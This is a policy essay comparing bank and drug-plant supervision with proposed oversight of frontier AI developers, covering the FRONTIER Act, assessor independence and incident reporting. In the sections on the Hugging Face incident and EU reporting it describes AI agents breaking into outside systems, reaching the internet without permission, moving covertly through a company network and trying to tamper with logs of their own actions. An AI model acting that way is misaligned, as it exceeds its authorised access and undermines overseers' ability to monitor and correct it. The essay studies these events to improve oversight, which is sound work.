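That figure is a good reason to inspect foreign plants more closely, but it is weak evidence about the effect of unannounced visits, because it compares foreign plants with American ones, which differ in many ways besides notice. A fair test would take similar plants, announce some of the visits and not others, and compare the findings. The GAO complained in 2022 that the FDA had not fully followed good practice in designing its trials of unannounced visits, and later that year Congress ordered a pilot programme to evaluate the effect of giving notice. The FDA's 2025 announcement contained no such comparison.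 Surprise very probably helps inspectors find more, but the official case for it has rested mainly on inspectors' experience.

The evidence at an AI developer is mostly on servers. Logs that staff cannot edit will be just as useful in three months, but chat messages may be deleted automatically before examiners arrive. With an honest company, a regulator could get much of the benefit of an unannounced visit by ordering it to preserve its records immediately, then visiting a few weeks later when the right engineers are available. A dishonest company could ignore the order, so the regulator would still want the option of visiting unannounced.

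### The case for supervising AI developers

Only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI, so a regulator could follow each of them as closely as the Federal Reserve follows the eight largest banking groups. It would not need to rank them, as the FDA does with thousands of sites.

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills, from the research organisation GovAI, argues for supervision, in which officials can gather non-public information outside a formal investigation and have discretion over what to do about it. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials would start with regular reports, then ask for more where something worried them, read internal documents and sit in on meetings. Their responses could range from informal advice to delaying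 a release or revoking a licence.

This would let the government learn about AI before writing detailed rules for it. Wills thinks many of the most serious risks are still speculative, and that rigid rules written now might be burdensome and irrelevant. Supervisors could also learn what a company's unreleased models can do and how its staff use them, which matters because a developer can become less safe between launches, for instance by giving an unreleased model more freedom to work on the next one.

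Fixed reporting rules are also easier to game than requests from an official who might ask for anything. If a regulator always requests the same five test scores, a company can improve those scores without making its model any safer.

Wills concedes several drawbacks. Companies may not know what will satisfy a supervisor with wide discretion, and an overzealous one could block useful products. Officials with access to company secrets would be a target for hackers. The most familiar worry is capture, where officials come to put the industry's interests ahead of the public's. They may hope for a job at the company, or have spent so long with its staff that they see things the same way. AI companies can pay several times a government salary, so the hope of a job would be an unusually strong temptation.

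The long relationships that keep permanent teams well informed also make capture more likely. Bank regulators try to limit this risk by rotating examiners between banks, typically every five years. Federal law also bars senior examiners from taking a job at a bank they examined until a year after they leave the agency. Another remedy is the horizontal examination, in which one team reviews the same subject at several banks, so that a lenient judgement at one stands out. These measures help, but in 2019 the GAO told the OCC that it could do more about capture in its supervision of large banks.

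Rotation also has a drawback, because examiners who move on after five years take much of their knowledge with them. At an AI company, where the technology changes completely in less time than that, a new examiner might take a long time to catch up.

Discretion is the harder objection, because the confidentiality of examinations also hides how officials use it. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the paper behind Wills's post, accepts that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could achieve that goal. It concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The last seems the most doubtful, because supervisors cannot reliably reduce a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

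### Bank regulators narrow their own findings

American bank regulators have recently moved towards the critics' position. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule on when examiners may issue a "matter requiring attention", a finding that a bank has to fix. Examiners could issue one only if the bank had broken a banking law, or if a practice departed from prudent standards and could reasonably be expected to materially harm the bank's finances or the deposit insurance fund. They could still raise lesser concerns, but only as suggestions.

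That autumn, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less effort on processes and documentation. From January 2026, the OCC also dropped examination work at community banks that only its own policies, not the statute, had required.

The regulators complain that examiners filled their reports with minor paperwork faults and paid too little attention to whether the bank could fail. Both sides can cite Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023 after supervisors saw serious problems but did not force it to fix them in time. A shorter list of findings might have helped supervisors concentrate on the dangerous ones, but a higher threshold for each finding might have made them even slower to act.

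An AI supervisor could not easily copy the new standard. If it found that a developer had deleted its failed safety tests, nobody could say how much harm this documentation fault was likely to cause, but the supervisor should still be able to make the company fix it. The critics do have a point, because officials who cannot judge whether a model is dangerous will be tempted to assess the developer's paperwork instead.

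### Private assessors inside the company

Governments may also lack the people to do the job. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the US government currently has neither the talent nor the political stability to supervise AI developers itself. Several departments want control of the subject, and expertise built in one could be wasted if another won. He proposes that private organisations put a few people permanently inside each leading company, where they would read its chat channels and logs and talk to its executives. They would report to whichever officials ended up in charge.

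Leicht also argues that this would be less intrusive than placing government officials in private companies. That may be true, but the arrangement would leave the assessors with little authority. They would watch, investigate and warn, and the government would decide whether to act. He would prefer a statute but expects Congress to move too slowly, so he suggests that the White House begin by telling companies to let the assessors in.

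The FRONTIER Act would put private assessment into law. Republican and Democratic sponsors introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's record of the bill, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no further action by 9 September. Eleven other or overlapping AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

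The sponsors' text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places its strictest duties on what it calls very large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that over the past three years have had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that reviews developers' safety practices. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license these organisations.

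The assessor would judge whether the company's safety framework, management and precautions were good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This test is so broad that two competent assessors could easily disagree. The review would cover models that only the company's staff use as well as those on sale.

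A separate section requires a yearly compliance audit, which also applies to somewhat smaller developers. The auditor would mainly check whether the company had followed its own framework. A company with a weak framework could pass every year, so the licensed assessor's judgement of whether the framework is adequate matters more.

The developer must give the assessor, on request, timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If the developer limits access in any material way, the assessor must describe the limit in its report. This statement, called a scope limitation, would let the government tell whether a clean result was based on full or partial access.

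The bill doesn't define "timely", so a company could argue about whether three weeks was quick enough. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes access "at any time", which is stronger than the bill's wording.

The assessor would choose how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. After that the bill sets a timetable:

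- The assessor sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company simultaneously, so the company cannot soften a draft before the government sees it.
- Within 14 days the company tells the assessor how it will correct any problems.
- Within another seven days the assessor gives a signed opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the Under Secretary its response, with that opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

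The company has to explain its redactions, and the Under Secretary can review any that look excessive. The government can also demand the unredacted report and its supporting material.

AI can change a lot in six months, and the bill allows for this. An assessor that decides new information undermines an earlier favourable conclusion must send a supplementary report within seven days. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's use. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

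This arrangement resembles the permanent team of examiners at a large bank more than a drug plant inspection. The assessor would follow one company continuously and have no need to arrive unannounced, but would still have to work with whatever records the company had made. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill's section on assessors requires assessors and developers to keep reports and supporting material for five years, but it doesn't require developers to record their safety tests as they run them.

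### Who should choose the assessor

The bill requires each developer to "retain" an assessor, which in practice means choosing one and paying it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives assessors a financial reason to be lenient. An assessor that gives a major client a failing assessment might lose the contract, and other developers would notice. A developer would not need to ask for a favourable report, since it could hire whichever firm was known to be the most lenient.

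The same problem would arise in the states trying the idea. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets it approve up to five assessors in a pilot scheme. According to AI Frontiers, certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. Companies would therefore have another reason to look for a lenient assessor.

The bill includes safeguards against conflicts of interest. Assessors would have to demonstrate independence from the industry to get a licence, disclose their funding, and certify in each report that they had no conflict of interest. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The GAO would report every year on whether assessors were independent in practice.

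These rules would help, but they do not remove the incentive. The bill forbids developers from making payment for the yearly compliance audit depend on the result. The section on licensed assessors contains no such ban and leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations. Even with a fixed fee, an assessor would still want the developer to hire it again the next year. The bill also gives licensed assessors immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assess, except for wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. A careless assessor would therefore mainly risk losing its licence, probably after the damage had occurred.

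Examinations can work even when the firm pays for them. The OCC gets nearly all its money from fees on the banks it examines, and drug companies pay a large share of the FDA's costs. The important safeguard is that a bank cannot replace an examiner who annoys it. When banks could come close to this by switching regulators, the results were poor. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched in 2007 from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being more accommodating. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress abolished the office in 2010.

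The simplest fix would be to let developers pay the assessor but have the government assign it and switch to a different one every few years. The bill may already leave some room for this. The Under Secretary can require a licensed assessor to produce a report that reproduces or validates earlier findings, and the wording doesn't limit this work to the assessor the developer chose.

Leicht argues instead that assessors are most vulnerable to capture now, because companies can decide whether to invite them at all. Once the government requires assessment, he says, assessors can be more adversarial. This is partly right. A developer could no longer refuse every assessor, but it could still refuse a particular one. Leicht also accepts that the government would have to watch the assessors too.

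AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to inspect carefully. This would probably work well for harms that are fairly common and limited in size. It looks much weaker for a catastrophe, because insurers have no history of claims to base prices on, and the loss could be larger than any insurer could pay.

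Any of these schemes would need more assessors than exist today. Leicht thinks METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, comes closest to being able to do the whole job, and that few others are near it. Until there are more capable assessors, competition or rotation among them would make little difference.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation that followed. It had no duty to let anyone in, but it asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine what had happened. Their 91-page report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

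Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) carried out the investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and state that they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Seven questions were in scope, and Redwood Research says it gives "preliminary answers" to them.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. Many of the most important events fell in that week, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of what came before and how the company responded afterwards. A bank examiner would probably have started with those periods, by asking who knew what and when. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible.

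*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the main model involved. They could read transcripts of what it had done, but they could not give it a similar task with one detail changed, which is an obvious way to test an explanation of its behavior. The model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so outsiders had no other way to try it.

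In simulated audits, Goyal and colleagues found that an auditor with little access to a model could sometimes make up for it with more queries or more computing power, for instance when measuring whether the model treated two groups differently. Access to the model's internal workings mattered most for detecting manipulated answers. They suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate access, queries and computing power together. The Hugging Face investigators could not query the main model at all, so they could not make up for limited access with more queries.

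OpenAI also controlled redactions. It agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information, as Redwood Research explains. It seems to have used this power lightly. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where their report says otherwise, the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring, but readers have to take it on trust, and it doesn't cover questions that were outside the scope from the start.

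| | Bank examiner | Assessor under the FRONTIER Act | Hugging Face investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The government | The developer, from licensed firms | OpenAI |
| Who sets the questions | The agency | The assessor, under federal rules | Seven questions agreed in advance |
| Time | All year at the largest banks | Continuous, with reports at least every six months | Six days on site |
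| Access | All the bank's affairs | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | Transcripts, but no queries to the main model |
| Control over the report | The agency writes it and normally keeps it secret | The government gets it unredacted on request; the developer redacts the public copy | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

The investigators did better than a bank examiner in one respect, since they published a long report that anyone can read and criticise. They were also open about the limits of their work. Six days of work by three specialists may well have produced more insight than months of work by officials who had never studied an AI agent.

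Even so, an examiner limited to seven agreed questions would not consider that an examination. If the answer to the third question pointed to a problem with the company's management, an examiner would investigate it. The researchers would have needed OpenAI's agreement to go further, and OpenAI could have refused without breaking any rule.

Critics have mostly blamed the terms rather than the people who accepted them. Leicht complains that the investigators had to explain everything they were not allowed to do. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, an online version of the report, wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. The aircraft's manufacturer gives the board technical help, but the board decides what to investigate and writes the report. The Decoder reports that METR itself has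 called for independent investigations into the root causes of such AI incidents.

The FRONTIER Act would go some way towards that. After a serious incident, the Under Secretary could order an assessment without waiting for an invitation, and the assessor could ask for access to staff and systems as well as transcripts. "Systems" would presumably include the model, although a developer might dispute whether running new experiments on it was reasonably necessary. If the developer refused, the assessor would at least have to record the refusal in its report.

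## Reports that firms must send without being asked

Examiners with full access to a firm still have to decide what to inspect first. Bank and drug regulators decide partly from standing reports, which firms must send on a fixed date or after certain events. Europe and California now require AI developers to report serious incidents, but neither requires anything as exact as the form that American banks fill in every quarter.

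### The quarterly call report

The form, known as the call report, shows a bank's finances on the last day of the quarter. Regulators use it to monitor each bank and the industry as a whole, according to the FDIC's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income*. If a bank's overdue property loans have doubled since the last report, examiners know to ask about them on their next visit.

They can make that comparison only if every bank means the same thing by "overdue". The form has separate columns for loans 30 to 89 days late and loans 90 days late or more. The instructions define each item, and come from FFIEC (2023), a council through which the banking agencies set common forms. If a bank and its regulator interpret a definition differently, the regulator can impose its own interpretation and make the bank amend earlier reports. Larger banks fill in more lines. A bank that crosses one of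 the main size thresholds generally has to keep filling in the extra lines until it has stayed below the threshold for four quarters in a row.

Software checks each report before the agencies accept it. Some checks catch blanks, and others catch errors that the bank must correct, such as columns that do not add up. A third kind flags unusual figures that may still be correct. If deposits doubled because the bank bought a rival, for example, the bank must explain this in writing (FFIEC 2004). The agencies keep these explanations confidential.

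Most banks have 30 days after the quarter ends to file, with no extensions. The chief financial officer signs a declaration that the report is correct, and two or three directors, depending on the type of bank, also attest to it. The bank cannot shift responsibility to its software supplier, and it should keep its working papers for three years. These rules catch honest mistakes with little effort and give senior people a reason to ask where a number came from before they sign. They do not stop deliberate fraud, since an invented loan entered on the correct line will pass every check.

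### Deadlines for bad news

A quarterly form is much too slow for reporting a cyberattack, so since 2022 federal rules have required a bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident has materially disrupted its business or is reasonably likely to. A phone call or an email is enough, because the regulator mainly needs to know that something is wrong.

Drug companies have a similar duty to file field alert reports. Suppose a company keeps samples from a batch of tablets and retests them after a year, when the rest of the batch is already in pharmacies. If a sample fails, the company must alert the FDA within three working days of receiving the result. The same deadline applies to contamination, significant deterioration and labelling that could lead someone to mistake one drug for another. The deadline starts even if no patient has become ill and the company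 has not yet confirmed that the failure is real. Under FDA guidance, the company can skip the report only if it shows within the three days that the test result was invalid.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held the derivatives in a portfolio run from London. Other traders nicknamed the man behind the trades the London Whale because his positions were so big. A Senate subcommittee published a report on its investigation in March 2013.

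The OCC had examiners stationed at the bank and was entitled to monthly reports on the investment office, including a management report with the office's financial results and a review of the values traders put on their own positions. The bank also sent risk reports showing when a business had exceeded its limits.

The bank stopped sending the management report for four months, starting in January 2012, Senator Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, said at a hearing described in American Banker's *Why Levin's Whale Hearing May Hurt More Banks Than JPM*. It also did not send the valuation reviews while the traders were building up their positions. The subcommittee found that other standard reports had left out the portfolio's results, and that the investment office had told the OCC in January that it planned to shrink the portfolio. Instead, the face value of the portfolio's contracts tripled,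 from $51 billion to $157 billion by the end of March.

The OCC did not ask for the missing reports, and news stories on 6 April surprised its examiners. The risk reports that did arrive showed the investment office repeatedly breaking its limits, but the examiners did not investigate. The office mainly managed spare cash, which probably made it seem dull to examiners. When Levin asked the office's former head and its former market risk chief who was supposed to send the missing reports, neither could answer in any detail.

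The bank deliberately withheld another set of figures. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told executives to stop sending them to the OCC because he thought they were too much information, according to the subcommittee's account in Treasury & Risk's *JP Morgan Misled Regulator, Investors* (2013). The bank also blamed a data breach. When the chief financial officer later agreed to resume the reports, Dimon reportedly raised his voice in anger.

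A regulator has good reason to call a bank when a monthly report stops just as a portfolio triples, but it will notice the missing report only if someone checks what arrives against a list of what is due. Nobody at the OCC seems to have done this for the investment office. An AI regulator could automate the check by listing every report it expects and alerting a named official the day after one fails to arrive.

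### Serious incidents in Europe and California

In July 2025 only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed its own law, SB 53, that autumn.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. Their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

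- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Commission has published a template for these reports, which states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds detail on some points that the Act leaves vague. Reports under the code should include the chain of events, the model involved and an analysis of the root cause. The code also sets deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

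Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The statute includes a fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but this counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

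Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger a report under this law. It falls outside the first three categories because nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below the statute's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category is closer. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the agents tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. They did so during an evaluation that tested hacking, so a prosecutor could argue that it was not designed to elicit deception. The prosecutor would still have to prove a materially increased catastrophic risk.

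OpenAI did notify the EU, but press accounts disagree about which incident it reported. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says the filing concerned a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Ten days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the German incident. A Commission spokesperson also told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third incident, in which, according to outside researchers, its agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry. Euractiv's account looks more reliable because it distinguishes the three incidents and because *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also says that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office.

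Bastians and Herbosch think the Act required that report but may not require one for future incidents. The definition does not mention cyberattacks, so a provider has to decide whether, for example, a break-in seriously harmed property or infringed somebody's rights. Euractiv suggests OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly.

The AI Office has since sent information requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests in October. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Its questions cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Lawyers dispute whether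 the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). One likely difficulty is that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype, while the Act mostly regulates models on the EU market.

### When does a company know?

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not help while a company is unaware of the incident. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. If California's 15-day limit had applied, it would have started that day and run until 4 August.

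But OpenAI had earlier warning signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission.

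Whether any of this counts as knowing depends on the rule. The bank rule starts the clock when the firm determines that it has a serious incident, and the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule starts it when the assessor reaches that conclusion. The field alert deadline starts when information arrives, which is harder for a company to postpone than a conclusion. Under its limit of three working days, a report on the June alert would have been due by 1 July, a week before the main attack began. A regulator could then have asked what the agents were doing on the network, though it might well have read the report and done nothing, as OpenAI's own staff did with the alert.

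If a rule counts the reporting deadline from when a company learns of an incident, a company that monitors its agents badly gets a later deadline. Regulators can partly fix this by requiring logs that would reveal an incident, and by counting the deadline from when a competent company would have noticed it.

### Harm or events

The European and Californian definitions depend mostly on harm, while the field alert depends on an event, so a failed test is reportable even if nobody swallowed a bad tablet. Definitions based on harm keep reports few and serious, but they give poor warning because the regulator hears about a danger only after it has hurt someone. California's legislature moved deliberately in this direction. An analysis by the California State Assembly records amendments that limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. As a result, the theft of a model's weights is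 not by itself a critical safety incident, even though a stolen model could do damage months later.

There is a serious case against making firms report every event. American financial firms file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, many of them defensively, because a firm rarely gets into trouble for reporting too much. Officials cannot read them all carefully. AI agents in security tests routinely do things that look like attacks, so a loose definition of a reportable event could bury the AI Office in reports of tests that went as planned. Filing reports would also take engineers away from real incidents. In response to such concerns, bank regulators writing the 36-hour rule dropped a draft definition that included potential harm to computer systems. They expected only about 150 notices a year.

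These objections apply most strongly to a rule that lists many events and sets a short deadline for reporting each one. A regulator could instead require prompt notice of a few events that are rare and easy to recognise, such as a model entering an outside organisation's computers without permission or someone stealing weights. Providers could count the lesser events and report the totals every quarter. The code of practice already goes some way towards this. Hennis points out that it requires providers to take account of near misses when they reassess their risks, although the Act never mentions near misses.

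### An illustrative quarterly return

California's SB 53 already requires regular reporting. Large developers must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are due every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, though the statute lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule. Each developer decides how to make its assessment, so officials cannot easily compare assessments from two companies, or one company's assessments from March and June. A return modelled on the call report would make every developer use the same definitions. The example below is an illustration, not a government proposal.

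| Item | What the provider would report | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Every model above a set amount of training computation, including those only staff use, with the dates of training and first use | Each model on the last return appears again or has a retirement date |
| Training computation | The total for the quarter, split by model | The parts add up to the total |
| Safety evaluations | Runs started, finished and abandoned, by model version and type of danger | Runs open at the start plus new runs equal those finished, abandoned and still open |
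| Internal agents | Hours that agents worked without a person approving each step | A large change needs a written explanation |
| Boundary events | Times a model reached a computer, account or network it had no permission to use, whatever the harm | The total is at least the number of such events already notified that quarter |
| Monitoring alerts | The share of agent runs under monitoring, the alerts raised, reviewed and closed without action, and the longest wait for a review | Alerts closed do not exceed alerts reviewed |
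| Access to weights | People and automated accounts able to copy each model's weights on the last day of the quarter | Every model in the first item has an entry |

The head of safety and at least two directors would sign the return within 30 days. Providers would have to enter a zero where they had nothing to report, because a blank could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody looked.

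Officials would need to interpret event counts carefully, because a provider that monitors its agents closely will find more boundary events than one that barely monitors them. This is why the sixth item covers how much monitoring took place. If the regulator judged providers by their event counts, providers would have a reason to monitor less.

This return would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the one for April to June would not have been due until 30 July. But it should have included the agents' unauthorised internet access in the spring and the alert of 27 June, and the directors could have asked about both before signing.

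## Requests that a firm cannot answer

A provider that wanted to fill in such a return honestly might still have to leave some lines blank. Bank and drug regulators run into this often. A firm may be unable to answer a request for any of four reasons:

- It has the data but cannot assemble it in time, because the pieces sit in dozens of separate systems.
- Nobody knows the answer, as when a test fails and no one can find out why.
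- Nobody made the record, or someone outside the firm holds it and will not send it.
- A law, often a foreign one, forbids the firm to hand the answer over.

A dishonest firm can claim any of these, so the regulator has to check the claim and decide what to do if it is true.

### Totals that banks could not add up

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, other banks needed to know how much it owed them, and many could not work it out quickly. A large bank might have lent to Lehman from New York, traded derivatives with it in London and held its bonds in Tokyo. Nobody had the total, because each office kept its own figure in its own computer system, under a slightly different name for Lehman.

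The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which the world's main bank regulators agree common standards, responded in January 2013 with its *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, which bankers call BCBS 239. Eleven of the 14 principles are for banks and three are for their supervisors. Under the principles, banks should be able to total their risks accurately, completely and quickly, including in a crisis, and to answer unexpected questions, such as how much they have lent to a given list of countries on a given date.

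The committee tells supervisors to test this by occasionally asking for data on a chosen risk at short notice. An examiner might give a bank two days to report its total exposure to airlines across every subsidiary. The bank cannot rehearse, and the examiner learns as much from how it produced the number as from the number. If 40 people had to spend two nights copying figures between spreadsheets, the bank probably could not produce the number in time during a market crash.

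The largest banks had until January 2016 to comply with the committee's principles. In a November 2023 progress report, the committee found that only two of 31 banks fully complied, and that there was no principle all 31 had fully put into practice. These were rich companies that had taken nearly eight extra years, so a firm that says it cannot assemble the requested information in time is often telling the truth, even when it has every reason to fix the problem.

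Repairs can take years even after regulators impose fines and binding orders, as Citigroup shows. In October 2020 the OCC fined its main bank, Citibank, $400 million over long-standing weaknesses in risk management, internal controls and data, and ordered it to fix them. The order also required Citibank to obtain the OCC's non-objection before any significant acquisition. The Federal Reserve issued a parallel order to the parent company. In July 2024 both agencies found that progress was too slow and imposed further fines totaling about $136 million. The OCC also amended its order to require Citibank to check every quarter whether it was putting enough money and staff into the work. The OCC withdrew that amendment in December 2025 but left the 2020 order in force.

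Fining a bank does not build the database it lacks, and these fines were small for a bank of Citigroup's size. The limit on acquisitions seems better suited to the problem, because a bank that cannot total its existing risks should not take on another company's. Part of the Federal Reserve's complaint in 2024 was that Citigroup had not put adequate temporary controls in place to manage the risk while its data was still poor.

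### A failed test with no explanation

Drug laboratories call a test result outside the permitted limits "out of specification". If a company cannot explain such a result, FDA rules require it to investigate, even if it has already shipped the batch, and to check other batches that might have the same fault.

The FDA took Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs, to court over practices that included retesting failed batches until they passed. In February 1993, Alfred Wolin, a federal judge in New Jersey, ruled in *United States v. Barr Laboratories* that a company cannot throw out a failing result just because a later one passes. It has to look for an assignable cause, meaning a specific error such as a wrongly diluted sample. But he did not accept that a company must always reject a batch after one unexplained failure.

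The FDA's guidance on out-of-specification results, revised in 2022, sets out a procedure for this. The analyst keeps the test solutions while a supervisor checks the calculations, the instrument and the method. If they find and document a laboratory error, they may invalidate the result and repeat the test. If they find none, the investigation extends to the factory, and a second analyst may retest the original sample. The company must fix the maximum number of retests in advance, so that it can't keep retesting until it gets a result it likes.

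Sometimes the investigation finds no cause. The guidance gives the example of a drug that should contain between 90% and 110% of the stated dose. The first test gives 89.5%, and seven retests give about 99%. Nobody finds a laboratory error, and production looks normal. The company's quality staff may reasonably conclude that the batch is good and release it, but they have to take the 89.5% into account and keep it in the batch record. The company may answer that it does not know the cause, provided that it can show how thoroughly it looked and keeps the unexplained result on record.

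### The money that KPMG could not find

Wirecard was a German payments company in the country's main share index. It said that much of its profit came from partner firms in Asia and the Middle East, which processed payments on its behalf, and that some of the proceeds were in accounts run by a trustee. After newspaper reports of false accounting, its supervisory board hired the audit firm KPMG in October 2019 for a special audit.

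On 22 April 2020, Wirecard announced that KPMG's audit had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting. KPMG published its report six days later. It could not establish whether the partners' revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. Wirecard had supplied some documents months late and others not at all, and the partners had refused to cooperate. KPMG also lacked the bank statements it needed for about €1 billion in the trustee accounts.

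In that announcement, Wirecard presented missing evidence as good news. Investors read KPMG's report differently, and the shares fell by about a quarter in a day. In June two banks in the Philippines told EY, the company's regular auditor, that documents confirming balances at their branches were forged. Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist and filed for insolvency on 25 June.

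KPMG did its job well by stating precisely what it could not verify, but it could do no more than that, and seven weeks passed before the banks' answer became public. A regulator should treat missing information on that scale as urgent, particularly when an outsider such as a bank could supply it in one letter. Records can be missing for innocent reasons, but this is less likely when they concern most of a company's profit and everyone who holds them refuses to talk.

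### Answers that the law forbids

Swiss law has long made it a crime for bankers to reveal their customers' affairs, and other countries restrict what companies may send to foreign officials. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the US Supreme Court heard the case of a Swiss company that was suing to recover property the American government had seized during World War II. The company could not produce a Swiss bank's records without risking prosecution at home. The court held that dismissing the case was too harsh because the company had made a genuine effort to comply, but that the trial judge could still draw inferences against it from the missing records.

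Congress was tougher on Chinese companies with shares listed in New York. For years, China's secrecy rule had stopped American inspectors from examining the work of those companies' auditors. A 2020 law threatened to ban trading in the shares if this continued, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. The rule proved more negotiable than it had looked once keeping it could hurt Chinese companies and not just American investors.

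An AI provider might say it cannot answer a request because privacy law protects its customers' conversations, or because secrecy law covers its work for a defence ministry. It should have to name the law and the records it covers. The provider could often withhold far less by removing names or letting officials read the material on its premises.

### The AI Office's first requests

On 24 August 2026, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under Article 91, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU.

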